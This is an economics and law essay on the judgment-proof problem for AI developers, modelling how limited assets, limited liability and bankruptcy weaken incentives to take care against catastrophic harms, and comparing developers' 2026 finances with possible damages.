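# Judgment-proof AI developers: when harm exceeds anything the law can make them pay

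## How liability deters harm, and what judgment-proof means

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that must decide whether to build a nuclear power plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility would be liable for all of them, but it cannot pay more than it owns, so a $5 billion accident would cost it no more than a $100 million one. The paper distinguishes two mistakes the utility might make, which are building a plant that is not worth the risk and, having built one, spending too little on making it safe.

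An injurer is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full the damages for which it is liable. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, used the term in this sense, though some lawyers reserve it for people who own nothing. Under Shavell's definition, even a very rich company is judgment-proof if it is liable for more harm than it can pay for. A nightclub owner may easily afford to compensate a guest for a broken wrist but be unable to pay for a fire that kills a roomful of guests. Liability for spoiled food, oil spills or drugs with bad side effects can exceed the assets of much larger businesses.

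An AI developer with $100 billion in assets could pay for any ordinary accident many times over. If one of its systems caused $1 trillion of harm, it could pay only a tenth. The other $900 billion would be excess harm, the part of a harm beyond what the injurer can pay.

Shavell credits the legal scholar Guido Calabresi with first stressing, in a 1970 book on the costs of accidents, that people have less reason to insure against harm they could not pay for. Summers (1983), in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, then analyzed the problem economically. Three years later, Shavell's article modeled precaution and insurance together and called the problem "judgment proof", the name still used today.

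### What the prospect of paying does

Tort law lets people sue whoever has wronged them, other than by breaking a contract. The claimant is usually a private party, such as a pedestrian hit by a car or a patient injured by a surgeon, and usually wants money. Compensatory damages are payment for the harm. In theory, they should leave the claimant indifferent between being injured and receiving the payment, and never being injured, as the law professor Gabriel Weil explains in AXRP's 2024 podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*.

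Damages are paid after harm occurs, but expecting to pay them gives people a reason to prevent it. A driver who expects to pay for anyone she hits has a reason to put her phone away and slow down, and perhaps to skip a trip she doesn't much need. If she didn't expect to pay, she could ignore the part of the cost of her driving that falls on strangers, which economists call an externality. AI products can create externalities too. When a company sells a system and a customer's use of it harms someone else, the price may not reflect that harm.

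*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the field, cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar that reaches a victim. Insurance can often compensate people more cheaply, so much of the economic case for tort law rests on deterrence, which is weaker when a defendant cannot pay.

An injurer ought to weigh expected harm, which is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. A bonfire with one chance in a thousand of burning down a neighbour's $300,000 house carries an expected harm of $300. If the utility's plant has the same chance of a $5 billion accident (the probability is only for illustration), the expected harm is $5 million, but the utility's expected payment is one-thousandth of $100 million, or $100,000. Now suppose that a $1 million safety system would halve the chance of the accident. The system is well worth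 installing because it would spare the public $2.5 million of expected harm, but the utility would lose money by installing it because its expected payments would fall by only $50,000.

Care is whatever an injurer spends or does to make its activity safer, such as installing a safety system. The activity level is how much the injurer engages in the risky activity, if at all. A motorist takes care by driving at a safe speed and paying attention, and the motorist's activity level is the number of miles driven. Even a perfectly careful motorist creates some risk with every extra mile.

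The distinction matters because the two main rules of liability treat it differently. Under strict liability, injurers must pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Under negligence, injurers must pay only if they took less care than the law requires. If someone runs a pedestrian over in an SUV, the court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed so large a car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people.

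Courts have a practical reason to leave that question alone, because they would struggle to work out how many miles a given person ought to drive. But as a result, Shavell shows, a negligence rule can lead people to take the right amount of care and still do too much of the activity. A careful driver pays nothing for the accidents that her extra miles cause. Under strict liability she pays for all of them, so she has reason to consider how much she drives as well as how carefully. Negligence is nonetheless the usual rule, and courts mostly reserve strict liability for especially dangerous activities.

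Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to the training and deployment of the most advanced AI systems, as they do to blasting. Developers would then owe money for more harms, but they would be no more able to pay. Inability to pay weakens deterrence under both strict liability and negligence, though Shavell's formal model implies that it reduces care less under negligence, where an injurer who takes enough care is not liable.

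Liability insurance can weaken deterrence, because the insurer collects a premium and pays the damages its customer owes. If the insurer can observe how careful its customers are and set premiums to match, they still have a financial reason to take care. Otherwise the result is moral hazard, the loss of care that follows when someone else pays for the harm. A motorist with full cover and a fixed premium, for example, has a little less reason to keep a safe distance. The Soviet Union barred liability insurance, apparently for fear of moral hazard.

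Judgment-proof injurers also won't reliably buy enough insurance voluntarily. Suppose a person has $30,000 and might become liable for $100,000. If he buys full coverage, 70% of his premium pays for losses he would never have borne without it, because nobody could have collected the other $70,000 from him. He may therefore rationally decline the policy, in which case the victim can still recover at most $30,000.

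### Limited liability and the unpaid claim

Company law generally prevents victims of a judgment-proof company from collecting from its shareholders, even if the shareholders are rich. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of the largest American companies, stockholders are not personally liable for the corporation's debts unless its founding certificate provides otherwise or their own conduct makes them liable. Someone who buys $1,000 of shares can normally lose no more than that $1,000. This "limited liability" protects only the owners. The company's own liability has no such limit, and its creditors can pursue everything it has. The owners therefore keep the whole gain if a dangerous venture succeeds but lose only their stake if it fails.

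When claims against a company exceed its assets, it often ends up in bankruptcy, the court process for dividing those assets among its creditors. The Congressional Research Service's *Bankruptcy Basics* (2022), a primer for members of the US Congress, sets out the order of payment in a liquidation. A trustee sells the company's property. Lenders who hold collateral, meaning property that the company pledged against a loan, are generally paid first from the proceeds of that property. The remaining creditors are paid in tiers. Each tier must be paid in full before the next receives anything, and if the money runs out partway through a tier, the creditors in it share what is left in proportion to their claims.

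Accident victims do not ordinarily hold collateral, so lenders who do are repaid from it first. Suppose the developer with $100 billion in assets has borrowed $40 billion against its data centres. Victims with $1 trillion in claims then have at most $60 billion to share, or 6% of their claims, and bankruptcy costs and the claims of suppliers and other creditors reduce that further. A company's total assets are therefore an upper bound on what victims could collect from it, and the actual amount may be much lower.

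The company still legally owes the other 94 cents. An individual who goes bankrupt can obtain a discharge, which cancels most remaining debts, but a liquidated company cannot. Congress wrote this rule to stop owners from liquidating a company and then resuming business free of its debts. In practice, a liquidated company usually dissolves, leaving victims with claims against a company that has no assets.

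Large companies often reorganise under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code instead of liquidating, as General Motors and Kmart did. The business keeps running while the company and its creditors negotiate a plan. Creditors should receive at least as much as they would in a liquidation, so victims may do better. But reorganisation may weaken deterrence, because the existing managers normally stay in charge during the process and the company may survive the disaster it caused.

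### Three ways a sanction falls short

The simplest reason an injurer pays less than the harm it caused is that it lacks the money. The damages it pays rise with the harm only until they equal its assets. Weil points out in his essay that once a possible harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no further financial reason to care how much larger the harm might get. If the $100 billion developer spent money to shrink a possible catastrophe from $1 trillion to $200 billion, it would spare other people $800 billion in harm without reducing the amount it could be made to pay.

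A cap on what an injurer can pay differs from a chance of escaping liability, although economists long treated the two as the same problem. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish them in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*. If the police find only half of all hit-and-run drivers, each driver expects to pay half of any harm, so a worse crash still costs the driver more. Under a cap, any harm beyond the cap adds nothing to what the injurer pays. The two problems have identical effects only when precautions change the probability of an accident but not its size, and when spending on precautions does not reduce the assets a court could seize. AI safety is unlikely to always meet these conditions, because some precautions, such as the ability to shut a system down quickly, would work mainly by keeping an accident small.

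A different failure occurs when no claimant or court survives to collect. Nobody can sue over human extinction, and a lesser catastrophe could still leave a country without a working legal system. The injurer's solvency then makes no difference. The $100 billion developer would pay $50 billion in damages for a harm of $50 billion, $100 billion for a harm of $1 trillion, and nothing for a harm that destroys the courts. The people who run the company would be among the victims, and Weil grants on AXRP that this gives them some reason for caution. But their own lives are a small part of what they would be putting at risk, and the law gives them no added reason to account for the rest.

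The sanction can also fail because no insurer will cover the loss. An injurer's lack of money matters much less when a solvent insurer covers the harm, as often happens with car accidents. In 2024 Weil understood the largest existing policies to stop at around $10 billion. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, compared this with the roughly $10 million per life that US regulators use, at which $10 billion would cover about 1,000 deaths. A policy of that size would raise the developer's means to $110 billion and leave $890 billion of the trillion-dollar harm unpaid. Weil had assumed a limit of $1 trillion in his academic work, but he regards how much insurers could actually cover as an open question.

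*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) defines uninsurable risk as the risk of a catastrophe so large that no court could enforce an award for it, either because the award would bankrupt the company or because the legal system had stopped working. A catastrophe that killed a million people would very probably qualify. At the value regulators place on a life, those deaths would amount to $10 trillion in harm. Courts tend to value lives somewhat lower, but no plausible discount would reduce the total to an amount a company and its insurer could pay.

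Tort law does not recognize a claim for some harms, so even a developer with unlimited funds would pay nothing for them. Weil mentions political disinformation, and also the case of a developer whose published research helps rivals catch up and so pushes a competitor into a careless release. No one could successfully sue the first developer over that release.

Someone else's wealth might make up the difference when an injurer is merely short of money, but if no court would survive the catastrophe, the threat of liability can deter only by taking effect beforehand. Proposals of both kinds include punitive damages (money on top of compensation) after smaller accidents that could have been far worse, compulsory insurance, minimum asset requirements, and bonds that an injurer lodges in advance and forfeits if harm occurs. Others would make rivals, owners or lenders pay the excess, charge developers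 for risk before any harm happens, or prohibit the dangerous activity.

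## How limited assets weaken precaution

Shavell's model has a single injurer who might cause an accident, and victims who can do nothing to prevent it. The injurer chooses how much to spend on care. Let x be that amount, h the harm an accident would do, and p(x) the probability of an accident. More care makes an accident less likely, but with diminishing returns, so the first million dollars reduces risk more than the tenth.

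Society bears both the cost of care and the expected harm, so the efficient level of care is the x that minimises

x + p(x)h

An extra dollar of care costs a dollar and lowers expected harm by −p′(x)h, where p′(x) is the change in probability per extra dollar (a negative number). More care is worth its cost until the two are equal, which happens at the efficient level x*, where

1 + p′(x*)h = 0

Under strict liability, an injurer with assets y pays for the whole harm or loses everything it has, whichever is less. It therefore minimises

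x + p(x)min(y, h)

If y is at least as large as h, this is the same problem as society's, and the injurer takes efficient care. If y is smaller, the injurer stops where

1 + p′(x)y = 0

When the harm would exceed the injurer's assets, each dollar spent on care saves the injurer less than it saves society, so the injurer spends too little on care. Any further increase in the harm doesn't lead the injurer to take more care, because a larger accident would cost the injurer no more.

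Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, use a simple form of Shavell's model in which the injurer is risk neutral, meaning it considers only its average cost. Shavell's proofs also cover risk-averse injurers, who would pay extra to avoid a gamble. He finds that injurers with very few assets take no care, and that above some point care rises with assets.

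### The $100 billion developer

To put numbers on the gap, suppose that the probability of an accident is

p(x) = p0·exp(−x/c)

Here p0 is the probability if the developer takes no care, and c measures how expensive the risk is to reduce. Every further c dollars of care cuts the remaining probability by about 63%, and every 2.3c dollars cuts it tenfold. Since p′(x) = −p(x)/c for this function, the two conditions imply that society would want the developer to keep spending on care until the remaining probability is c/h, while the developer will stop at c/y.

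Let c be $100 million, with the same $1 trillion harm and $100 billion in assets as before. The efficient remaining probability is then 0.01%, but the developer stops at 0.1%. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows what it costs to reduce the risk from an advanced AI system, or whether the risk falls so smoothly. In this model, though, the developer leaves ten times the efficient probability whatever the value of c, because the ratio of the two probabilities is h/y.

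The amounts of money involved also depend on p0. If it is 10%, developers with different assets would behave as follows.

| Developer's assets | Spending on care | Remaining probability | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0 | 10% | $100 billion |
| $10 billion | $230 million | 1% | $10 billion |
| $100 billion | $461 million | 0.1% | $1 billion |
| $1 trillion or more | $691 million | 0.01% | $100 million |

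The $100 billion developer spends two-thirds of what it should on precaution, but another $230 million would remove nine-tenths of the remaining risk and spare other people $900 million of expected harm.

The developer will also release systems that it shouldn't. Its expected payment is 0.1% of $100 billion, or $100 million, which brings its total cost of release to $561 million. Even with efficient care, the cost to society would be $791 million: $691 million of care and $100 million of expected harm. Suppose for simplicity that the developer's earnings equal the whole benefit of a system. It would release a system worth $700 million, although no amount of care could bring the cost to society below that benefit. It would also release one worth $1 billion, which would be worthwhile with efficient care, but the care the developer actually chooses raises the cost to society to about $1.46 billion.

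The same reasoning applies to investors deciding which companies to fund. The law professors Hansmann and Kraakman point out in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that a hazardous company can be a good investment for its shareholders even when its net value to society is negative. Too much money therefore flows into hazardous industries as a whole.

Care in this model changes only the probability of an accident. Many real precautions limit the damage instead, and an injurer with limited assets has even less reason to pay for those. *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability* (Ganuza and Gomez, 2003) summarises work by Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest on injurers who can choose how much to spend on each kind of precaution. Under strict liability, an injurer whose assets fall below a high threshold spends nothing on limiting the damage, although it may still spend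 a reasonable amount on prevention. An AI developer in that position might test a model thoroughly before release but have no plan for containing it afterwards.

### Why the developer would not insure

Insurance could close the gap if the developer chose to buy it. If an insurer could observe the developer's care and charged a premium equal to the expected harm, a fully insured developer would spend the efficient amount on care, $691 million, and pay a premium of $100 million. The total, $791 million, is $230 million more than it costs the developer to go uninsured. Almost all of the premium would cover harm for which victims could never have collected compensation from an uninsured developer.

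Shavell proves that a risk-neutral injurer whose assets are smaller than the harm will never buy insurance on these terms. A risk-averse injurer will buy full coverage if its assets are above a critical level and none if they are below it. When insurers cannot observe care, the critical level is higher. Injurers who do insure then choose only partial coverage, because full coverage would leave them no reason to be careful and its premium would therefore be very high.

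A large AI company is probably closer to the risk-neutral case. Hansmann and Kraakman note that the shareholders of a publicly traded company can largely eliminate its liability risk by spreading their money over many companies. Managers may be more cautious than shareholders, because their jobs and reputations are tied to one firm, but it would be unwise to rely on their caution to make companies buy a trillion dollars of cover voluntarily. This is why there are proposals to make insurance compulsory.

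### Why negligence holds up better

A negligence rule can encourage care even from injurers who could not pay for the harm in full, because the last dollar needed to reach the legal standard removes their liability altogether. This incentive is much stronger than the one under strict liability, where an extra dollar of care makes the injurer only slightly less likely to pay.

Suppose courts set the standard of care at the efficient level, x*. The injurer then compares the cost of meeting the standard with the cost of falling short, which is the cost of the care it would take under strict liability plus its expected payment. Shavell's first proposition shows that the injurer meets the standard once its assets pass a threshold lower than the harm. Under strict liability, by contrast, a risk-neutral injurer takes efficient care only if its assets at least equal the harm.

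For the probability function above, the threshold is h/e, or about 37% of the harm. Ganuza and Gomez obtain the same fraction from a mathematically equivalent example. With a $1 trillion harm, a developer with $400 billion would take efficient care under negligence, but under strict liability it would stop reducing the probability of harm at 0.025%.

The $100 billion developer is well below the threshold. Meeting the standard would cost it $691 million and ignoring it would cost $561 million, so the developer would choose to be negligent and take the same care as under strict liability. A negligence rule would help if the harm were smaller. For a $200 billion accident, due care would cost $530 million, and the developer would comply.

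Ganuza and Gomez conclude from this that courts can get such an injurer to take more care by setting a lower standard. If the standard for the $1 trillion risk were just under $561 million of care, the developer would find it cheaper to comply, and the probability of harm would fall from 0.1% to about 0.037%. That is still nearly four times the efficient level, but it is the lowest a negligence rule can achieve with these assets. But a court would have to know the company's wealth and its costs of care, and would have to hold poorer companies to a laxer standard.

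Even the ordinary version of the rule is hard for courts to apply. They have long experience judging whether someone drove carefully, but for the most advanced AI systems they would have to judge whether a developer should have run another month of tests, or whether a safeguard was strong enough, when experts themselves may disagree. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) suggests that a similar difficulty may lead US states to prefer strict liability for toxic pollution, because regulators may find it hard to define negligence or to tell when a company has been negligent. If courts used normal industry practice as the standard of care, a developer could avoid liability by being only as careful as its equally judgment-proof rivals.

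A negligence rule also does not limit a developer's activity level, and the same is true for solvent companies. In the $200 billion example, a developer that met the standard of care would still impose $100 million of expected harm on other people, and would ignore all of it when deciding whether to release the system. Shavell adds that limited assets make excessive activity worse.

### Care that costs money, and fear of losses

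Shavell treats care as effort, such as paying attention at the wheel, which leaves the injurer's bank balance unchanged. But much of what an AI developer does for safety costs money, and after an accident victims could have claimed that money. Beard explored this in a 1990 article, *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, and Miceli and Segerson give a simpler version. An injurer that cannot pay in full now minimises

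x + p(x)(y − x)

and stops where

−p′(x)(y − x) = 1 − p(x)

The right-hand side is the real cost to the injurer of another dollar of care. It is less than a dollar because the injurer would lose that dollar anyway if an accident happened. Miceli and Segerson describe the difference as a "subsidy" to care. If the subsidy is large enough, an injurer that cannot pay for the harm may take more than the efficient amount of care.

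This result matters for the theory but hardly affects rare catastrophes, because the subsidy equals the probability of an accident. A company with a one-in-five chance of an accident gets back 20 cents of each dollar it spends on care, while a developer with a 0.1% chance gets back a tenth of a cent. Spending on care also slightly weakens the incentive to take care, because it reduces what the developer still has to lose. In the running example, this second effect is larger, and the remaining probability of an accident rises from 0.1% to 0.1004%.

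van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, argue that Beard's result depends on companies behaving irrationally. Shareholders of a company that might go bankrupt should take any spare cash out as dividends straight away, rather than leave it for accident victims. A dollar spent on care is then a dollar less in dividends, so it costs them the full dollar, and Shavell's original conclusion returns. I doubt the objection fits every AI developer, since a fast-growing company can have good reasons to put its revenue into data centres instead of dividends, but at a tenth of a cent per dollar not much hangs on the dispute.

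The choice between liability rules is less settled when care costs money. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability then produces more care than negligence, whereas Miceli and Segerson find that negligence still produces efficient care over a wider range of assets. They may disagree partly because they analyze different negligence rules. Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, points out that MacMinn's negligent injurer pays only for the harm its negligence caused.

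Friehe argues that, contrary to Shavell's prediction, injurers who dislike risk can take more care when they can't pay for the whole harm than when they can. An injurer who would lose everything in an accident has more to protect as he grows richer, so he takes more care. Once he can pay for the whole harm, further wealth makes the same loss easier to bear, and his care may decline. In Friehe's example, the harm is 10 units, and injurers with assets between 9 and 10 units take more care than those with 15.6 or more.

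The exception applies to injurers who could almost pay for the harm. Friehe agrees with Shavell that care rises with assets when assets are less than the harm. The $100 billion developer could pay a tenth of the harm, far less than the nine-tenths in Friehe's example. Diversified shareholders also have less reason to be risk averse.

### When there is nothing to collect

If a catastrophe would leave no court or claimant, no one could collect anything from the developer. The developer then minimises only x, its spending on care, so it spends nothing.

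The incentive starts to fade well before that extreme, as courts become less likely to survive the disaster and collect damages. Suppose a developer with $100 billion thinks courts would have only a 10% chance of collecting its assets after a particular disaster. It will behave as if it had $10 billion, and stop adding precautions once the probability of the disaster is down to 1%. If it thinks the chance of collection is only 1%, it will behave as if it had $1 billion and take no care.

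Liability can apply to irreversible harm, as when courts award damages for a death. But it fails completely for human extinction, or for a permanent loss of human control over AI in which no independent court remained. Because these outcomes would be permanent, legislators would also have no chance to raise penalties or tighten rules afterward, as they can after most accidents.

The economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that liability, regulation and bargaining often control catastrophes poorly, because catastrophes are rare and their losses are extreme. A zero in the liability model is therefore a reason to consider other policies, but it isn't evidence that any of them would succeed.

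### Would developers be careful for their own sake?

As Weil grants, the people who run an AI company would be among the victims of human extinction, so they have some incentive to prevent it. The model gives a rough estimate of how much. At the $10 million per life that US regulators use, the lives of a company's 5,000 employees are worth $50 billion. If the company gave full weight to its employees' wish to stay alive, it would be about as careful as a company with $50 billion to lose, and would stop reducing the risk once the probability of extinction fell to 0.2%. But extinction would kill eight billion people, a loss of $80,000 trillion at the same value per life, and the efficient probability would be about one in 800 million. Because the employees bear only one part in 1.6 million of the loss, the company would accept 1.6 million times too much risk.

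I don't trust the probability function at such tiny numbers, but the employees' share of the loss doesn't depend on it. That share would be even smaller if the comparison included everyone who might have lived later.

In practice a much smaller group usually decides. At the regulators' figure, the lives of ten executives are worth $100 million, which is too little to justify any care in the running example. The executives may value their own lives and those of their families much more highly. But an executive who puts that value at $1 billion would still count a 1% chance of extinction as a personal cost of 1% of that, or $10 million. Someone whose shares could gain billions from a successful release might accept that risk, even though it would mean 80 million expected deaths.

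Self-interest also leads people to take precautions only if they believe in the danger. *Banking on "Green Money"* (Boyd, 1996) cites research showing that people routinely underestimate the probability or scale of rare disasters. Damages have the same weakness, since a developer that thinks an accident is impossible won't expect to pay for one. With AI, people who think the risk is high may also be less willing to work at the companies creating it, which would leave more of the decisions to people who think it is low.

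Competition weakens the incentive further. Suppose a developer thinks that if it holds back a dangerous system, a rival is 90% likely to release an equally dangerous one. Holding back then removes only a tenth of the danger to its own employees but gives up the whole profit. The $50 billion that their lives add to the company's stake now counts for $5 billion. Several developers could reason this way and all release their systems, even if each would prefer that everyone stopped.

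This applies more to the decision to build a system than to the care taken in building it. A rival's dangerous system doesn't make a developer's own system any safer, so the developer's precautions still protect its employees. But precautions often take time. A developer that believes its rivals are less careful may decide that a delay would increase the total risk by letting them get ahead. That belief could be correct in a particular case, but every developer has a motive to hold it.

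Many catastrophes would leave the developer's staff unharmed. If an AI system helped someone disable the power grid on another continent, the harm might reach $1 trillion without endangering anyone at the company. The employees' concern for their own survival would then not make the developer more cautious, and its legal incentive would still be capped at $100 billion.

### Small companies in hazardous industries

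If limited assets protect companies from liability, dangerous work should move towards companies with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this shift in the United States. They studied hazards such as workplace carcinogens, which may cause disease many years after exposure. The damages can be very large, and the delay gives a company plenty of time to arrange its affairs to avoid paying them. They expected large companies to leave their most hazardous production steps to small, separate firms.

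Ringleb and Wiggins used regression analysis to study the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980. Strict liability was not yet routine in 1967, but companies expected it by 1980. According to van 't Veld and colleagues, the study measured each industry's hazard by how often its workers were exposed to proven or suspected carcinogens, and found a strong association between hazard and small-firm entry. Boyd reports that Ringleb and Wiggins attribute a 20% rise in the number of small American corporations over the period to companies' efforts to escape liability.

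That is a large effect, but there are reasons to be careful with it. Ringleb and Wiggins observed where small firms appeared but not why people founded them, and industries with many carcinogens may have differed from others in ways that also favoured small firms. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that the study does not report how many of the new firms were subsidiaries of larger companies rather than independent. Subsidiaries would suggest that parent companies were deliberately shielding their assets, while independent firms might have entered for other reasons.

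van ’t Veld and colleagues offer one such reason. Even if no large company divested anything, small firms could undercut their larger rivals because bankruptcy would spare them part of the cost of an accident. They regard this as an addition to the original explanation, since a 1992 study by Barney, Edwards and Ringleb used the same data and found more direct evidence that companies in hazardous industries had stopped doing so many production steps themselves. Their model also has an important exception. If large companies are sufficiently better at preventing accidents, liability favours them instead. This could well be true of AI, where a developer can test a model once and then sell it to millions of customers.

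Later evidence on pollution gives the story mixed support. Alberini and Austin studied spills of hazardous substances between 1987 and 1995, when the number of US states with strict liability for polluters rose from 27 to 40. States with more serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability, so a simple comparison would make the policy look worse than it was. After adjusting for this, they found that strict liability made spills less serious. They also found signs that companies were moving risky processes to smaller firms, and in 1999 they called this widespread. They were more cautious in the abstract of another version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, where they wrote that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes but that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown in response to state policy.

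I take this as reasonable evidence that companies respond to the limits of liability, but weak evidence for the 20% figure. It also shows that liability can reduce harm even when some of the companies can't pay in full.

None of these studies concerns a harm many times larger than the biggest company in the industry, and the effect on company size could differ for such a harm. Hansmann and Kraakman give the example of a small taxi company, which has a considerable chance of injuring someone but would rarely cause damage far beyond its own value. Buying another cab gives anyone its other cabs injure more to collect, so the company has a reason to stay small. When a company instead has a small chance of causing damage far beyond its value, as in the Bhopal chemical disaster, most of the extra harm from expansion falls on other people. If expansion also raises the probability of disaster faster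 than it raises output, limited liability may encourage the company to grow too large. The $100 billion developer could be in that position.

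## What AI developers could pay compared with the harm they could cause

Whether an AI developer is judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm. In late 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could pay for a $1 billion accident out of cash, but no company could pay for a disaster as costly as the COVID-19 pandemic.

### How large the harm could be

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much damage an advanced AI system might do, so people who write about AI liability use other disasters as benchmarks. Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, caused about $125 billion of damage. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. Roughly half of that was lost output, and the rest was the value they placed on early deaths and damaged health.

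Legislators have set their thresholds much lower. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. New York's RAISE Act also uses a $1 billion threshold. These thresholds determine which risks developers must plan for and don't predict how much damage a disaster would do.

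Known losses from AI are smaller still, with few exceptions. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives examples ranging from 812 Canadian dollars for false information from an Air Canada chatbot to the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright case. Neither company came close to failing as a result. The argument that harm could exceed what developers can pay therefore depends on comparing their actual finances with disasters that have not happened.

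### Trout's $20 billion test

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) asks whether a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt each of the main AI developers. Trout chose that amount because he didn't want to guess the size of a catastrophe, and because it is about the most liability cover that any company has managed to buy. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, pay out a few billion dollars, and some companies hold several. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though he says it did not fund the research.

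Google's parent company Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed the test easily. Each had net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Trout thought a $20 billion liability would very plausibly bankrupt the smaller companies. He put yearly revenue at about $100 million for Cohere, $30 million for Mistral and less than $10 million for Imbue. Most of what such companies own is intangible, such as algorithms, a brand and staff know-how, and these assets often sell for little in a bankruptcy. Staff can also leave for a rival, because California does not enforce noncompete agreements. Trout included Anthropic in this group, with yearly revenue of about $2 billion and a valuation of $60 billion, but thought it was the most likely of them to survive by raising more money.

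OpenAI's ability to pay was harder to judge. Investors had valued it at $300 billion in March 2025, but it had lost an estimated $5 billion the year before and probably did not have $20 billion in cash. After a disaster, its backers might have put in more money or rushed to sell.

Trout considered Elon Musk's company xAI less likely to be judgment-proof, partly because it controlled a very large supercomputer and partly because Musk was worth about $374 billion. The second reason is weak because limited liability means Musk's fortune would help xAI's victims only if he chose to rescue the company.

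### Anthropic's finances in late 2026

Trout's figures for the start-ups are now out of date. Anthropic had to disclose its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that its revenue for the third quarter alone was $17.0 billion, more than eight times what Trout gave for a whole year.

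*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the company's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion before the share sale, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its money on hand at $131 billion. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, Anthropic planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, including about 24 million on behalf of existing shareholders. Demand was higher, and the offering came to 980 million shares at $83, or about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If the existing shareholders sold no more than planned, Anthropic received a little under $80 billion before fees.

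Anthropic therefore had roughly $200 billion it could spend at short notice, twice the assets of the developer in the running example. It would now pass Trout's test with ten times the required amount.

If Anthropic went bankrupt, though, victims would have to share that money with its suppliers, who could claim damages for broken contracts. Rijo reports from the amended prospectus that Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases over the next two decades, nearly all of it on computing. Tully counted $630 billion of such contracts in the original filing, of which $441 billion (70%) could not be canceled.

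Suppose Anthropic had $200 billion left and owed victims $1 trillion and suppliers $441 billion, with no creditor holding collateral. Each creditor would get about 14 cents on the dollar, so the victims would receive $139 billion in total, instead of the $200 billion they would get if Anthropic owed the suppliers nothing. The suppliers' claims would probably be smaller than $441 billion, because they could rent the computers to someone else and claim only the shortfall. But after an AI catastrophe, they might struggle to find other customers.

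The $200 billion will also shrink as Anthropic spends it. Investors supplied the money to expand the business, and no law requires the company to set any of it aside to compensate people its products might harm.

### OpenAI, Google and smaller developers

OpenAI's last valuation was $852 billion, according to Fortune (2026). A $20 billion liability would be about 2% of that, compared with 7% of the valuation Trout used, so OpenAI could probably raise the money more easily now. The same article mentions reports that OpenAI's finances were weaker than Anthropic's, so its valuation is a poor guide to how much cash it could produce quickly.

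Alphabet made a profit of about $132 billion in 2025, on revenue of more than $400 billion. It could pay $20 billion out of two months' profit. A liability of $1 trillion, however, would exceed the company's net assets and take more than seven years of profits to pay at the 2025 rate.

The gap is widest for small developers, especially those that release open-weight models. An open-weight developer publishes its model's parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Such a model might have millions of users who pay the developer nothing, so the developer may earn little even if its model could do great harm. The developer also cannot withdraw the model once other people have copies. In the earlier economic model of precaution, a developer with $1 billion in assets spent nothing on reducing a $1 trillion risk, and many small developers have far less than $1 billion.

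Some open-weight developers, such as DeepSeek, operate from China. An American victim could find it very hard to enforce a judgment there even if the company had the money. Such a developer might pay nothing, so it could have less incentive to take care than its assets suggest.

### Why victims cannot collect market value

Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of their first day of trading, according to the Associated Press. A company with that market value might still be unable to pay for a $1 trillion harm, because market value is not money the company holds. It is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares, and the price depends mainly on the profits that investors expect over many years.

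A company can turn some of its market value into cash by selling new shares, but buyers would look at its prospects after the catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $1.75 trillion becomes liable for $1 trillion. If investors still think the business would be worth $1.5 trillion without that debt, they could supply the money to pay the victims in exchange for shares, because the business would be worth $500 billion more than it owed. If customers leave, or a government orders the company to switch off its models, the business might be worth only $300 billion. Nobody would then put in $1 trillion to save it, and the victims could get at most $300 billion, perhaps as shares in a reorganised company.

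The catastrophe could easily cause such a fall by itself. It would probably also hurt other AI companies, the most likely buyers of a failed developer's technology. Anthropic would have little physical property to sell, because it mostly rents its computers. Tully found that Anthropic spent only $482 million on capital equipment in the first half of 2026.

Market value still matters for deterrence, because shareholders lose the value of their shares if the company fails, whether or not the victims gain anything. Trout criticises the standard judgment-proof model for counting only the money an injurer has now and leaving out the future profits it would lose.

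If Anthropic's shareholders expected to lose $1.75 trillion, the company could have reason to take efficient care against a $1 trillion harm. For a $16 trillion harm, the probability function in the earlier example implies that the company would leave the risk at about nine times the efficient level. If shareholders expected to lose only $200 billion from that same harm, it would leave the risk at 80 times the efficient level.

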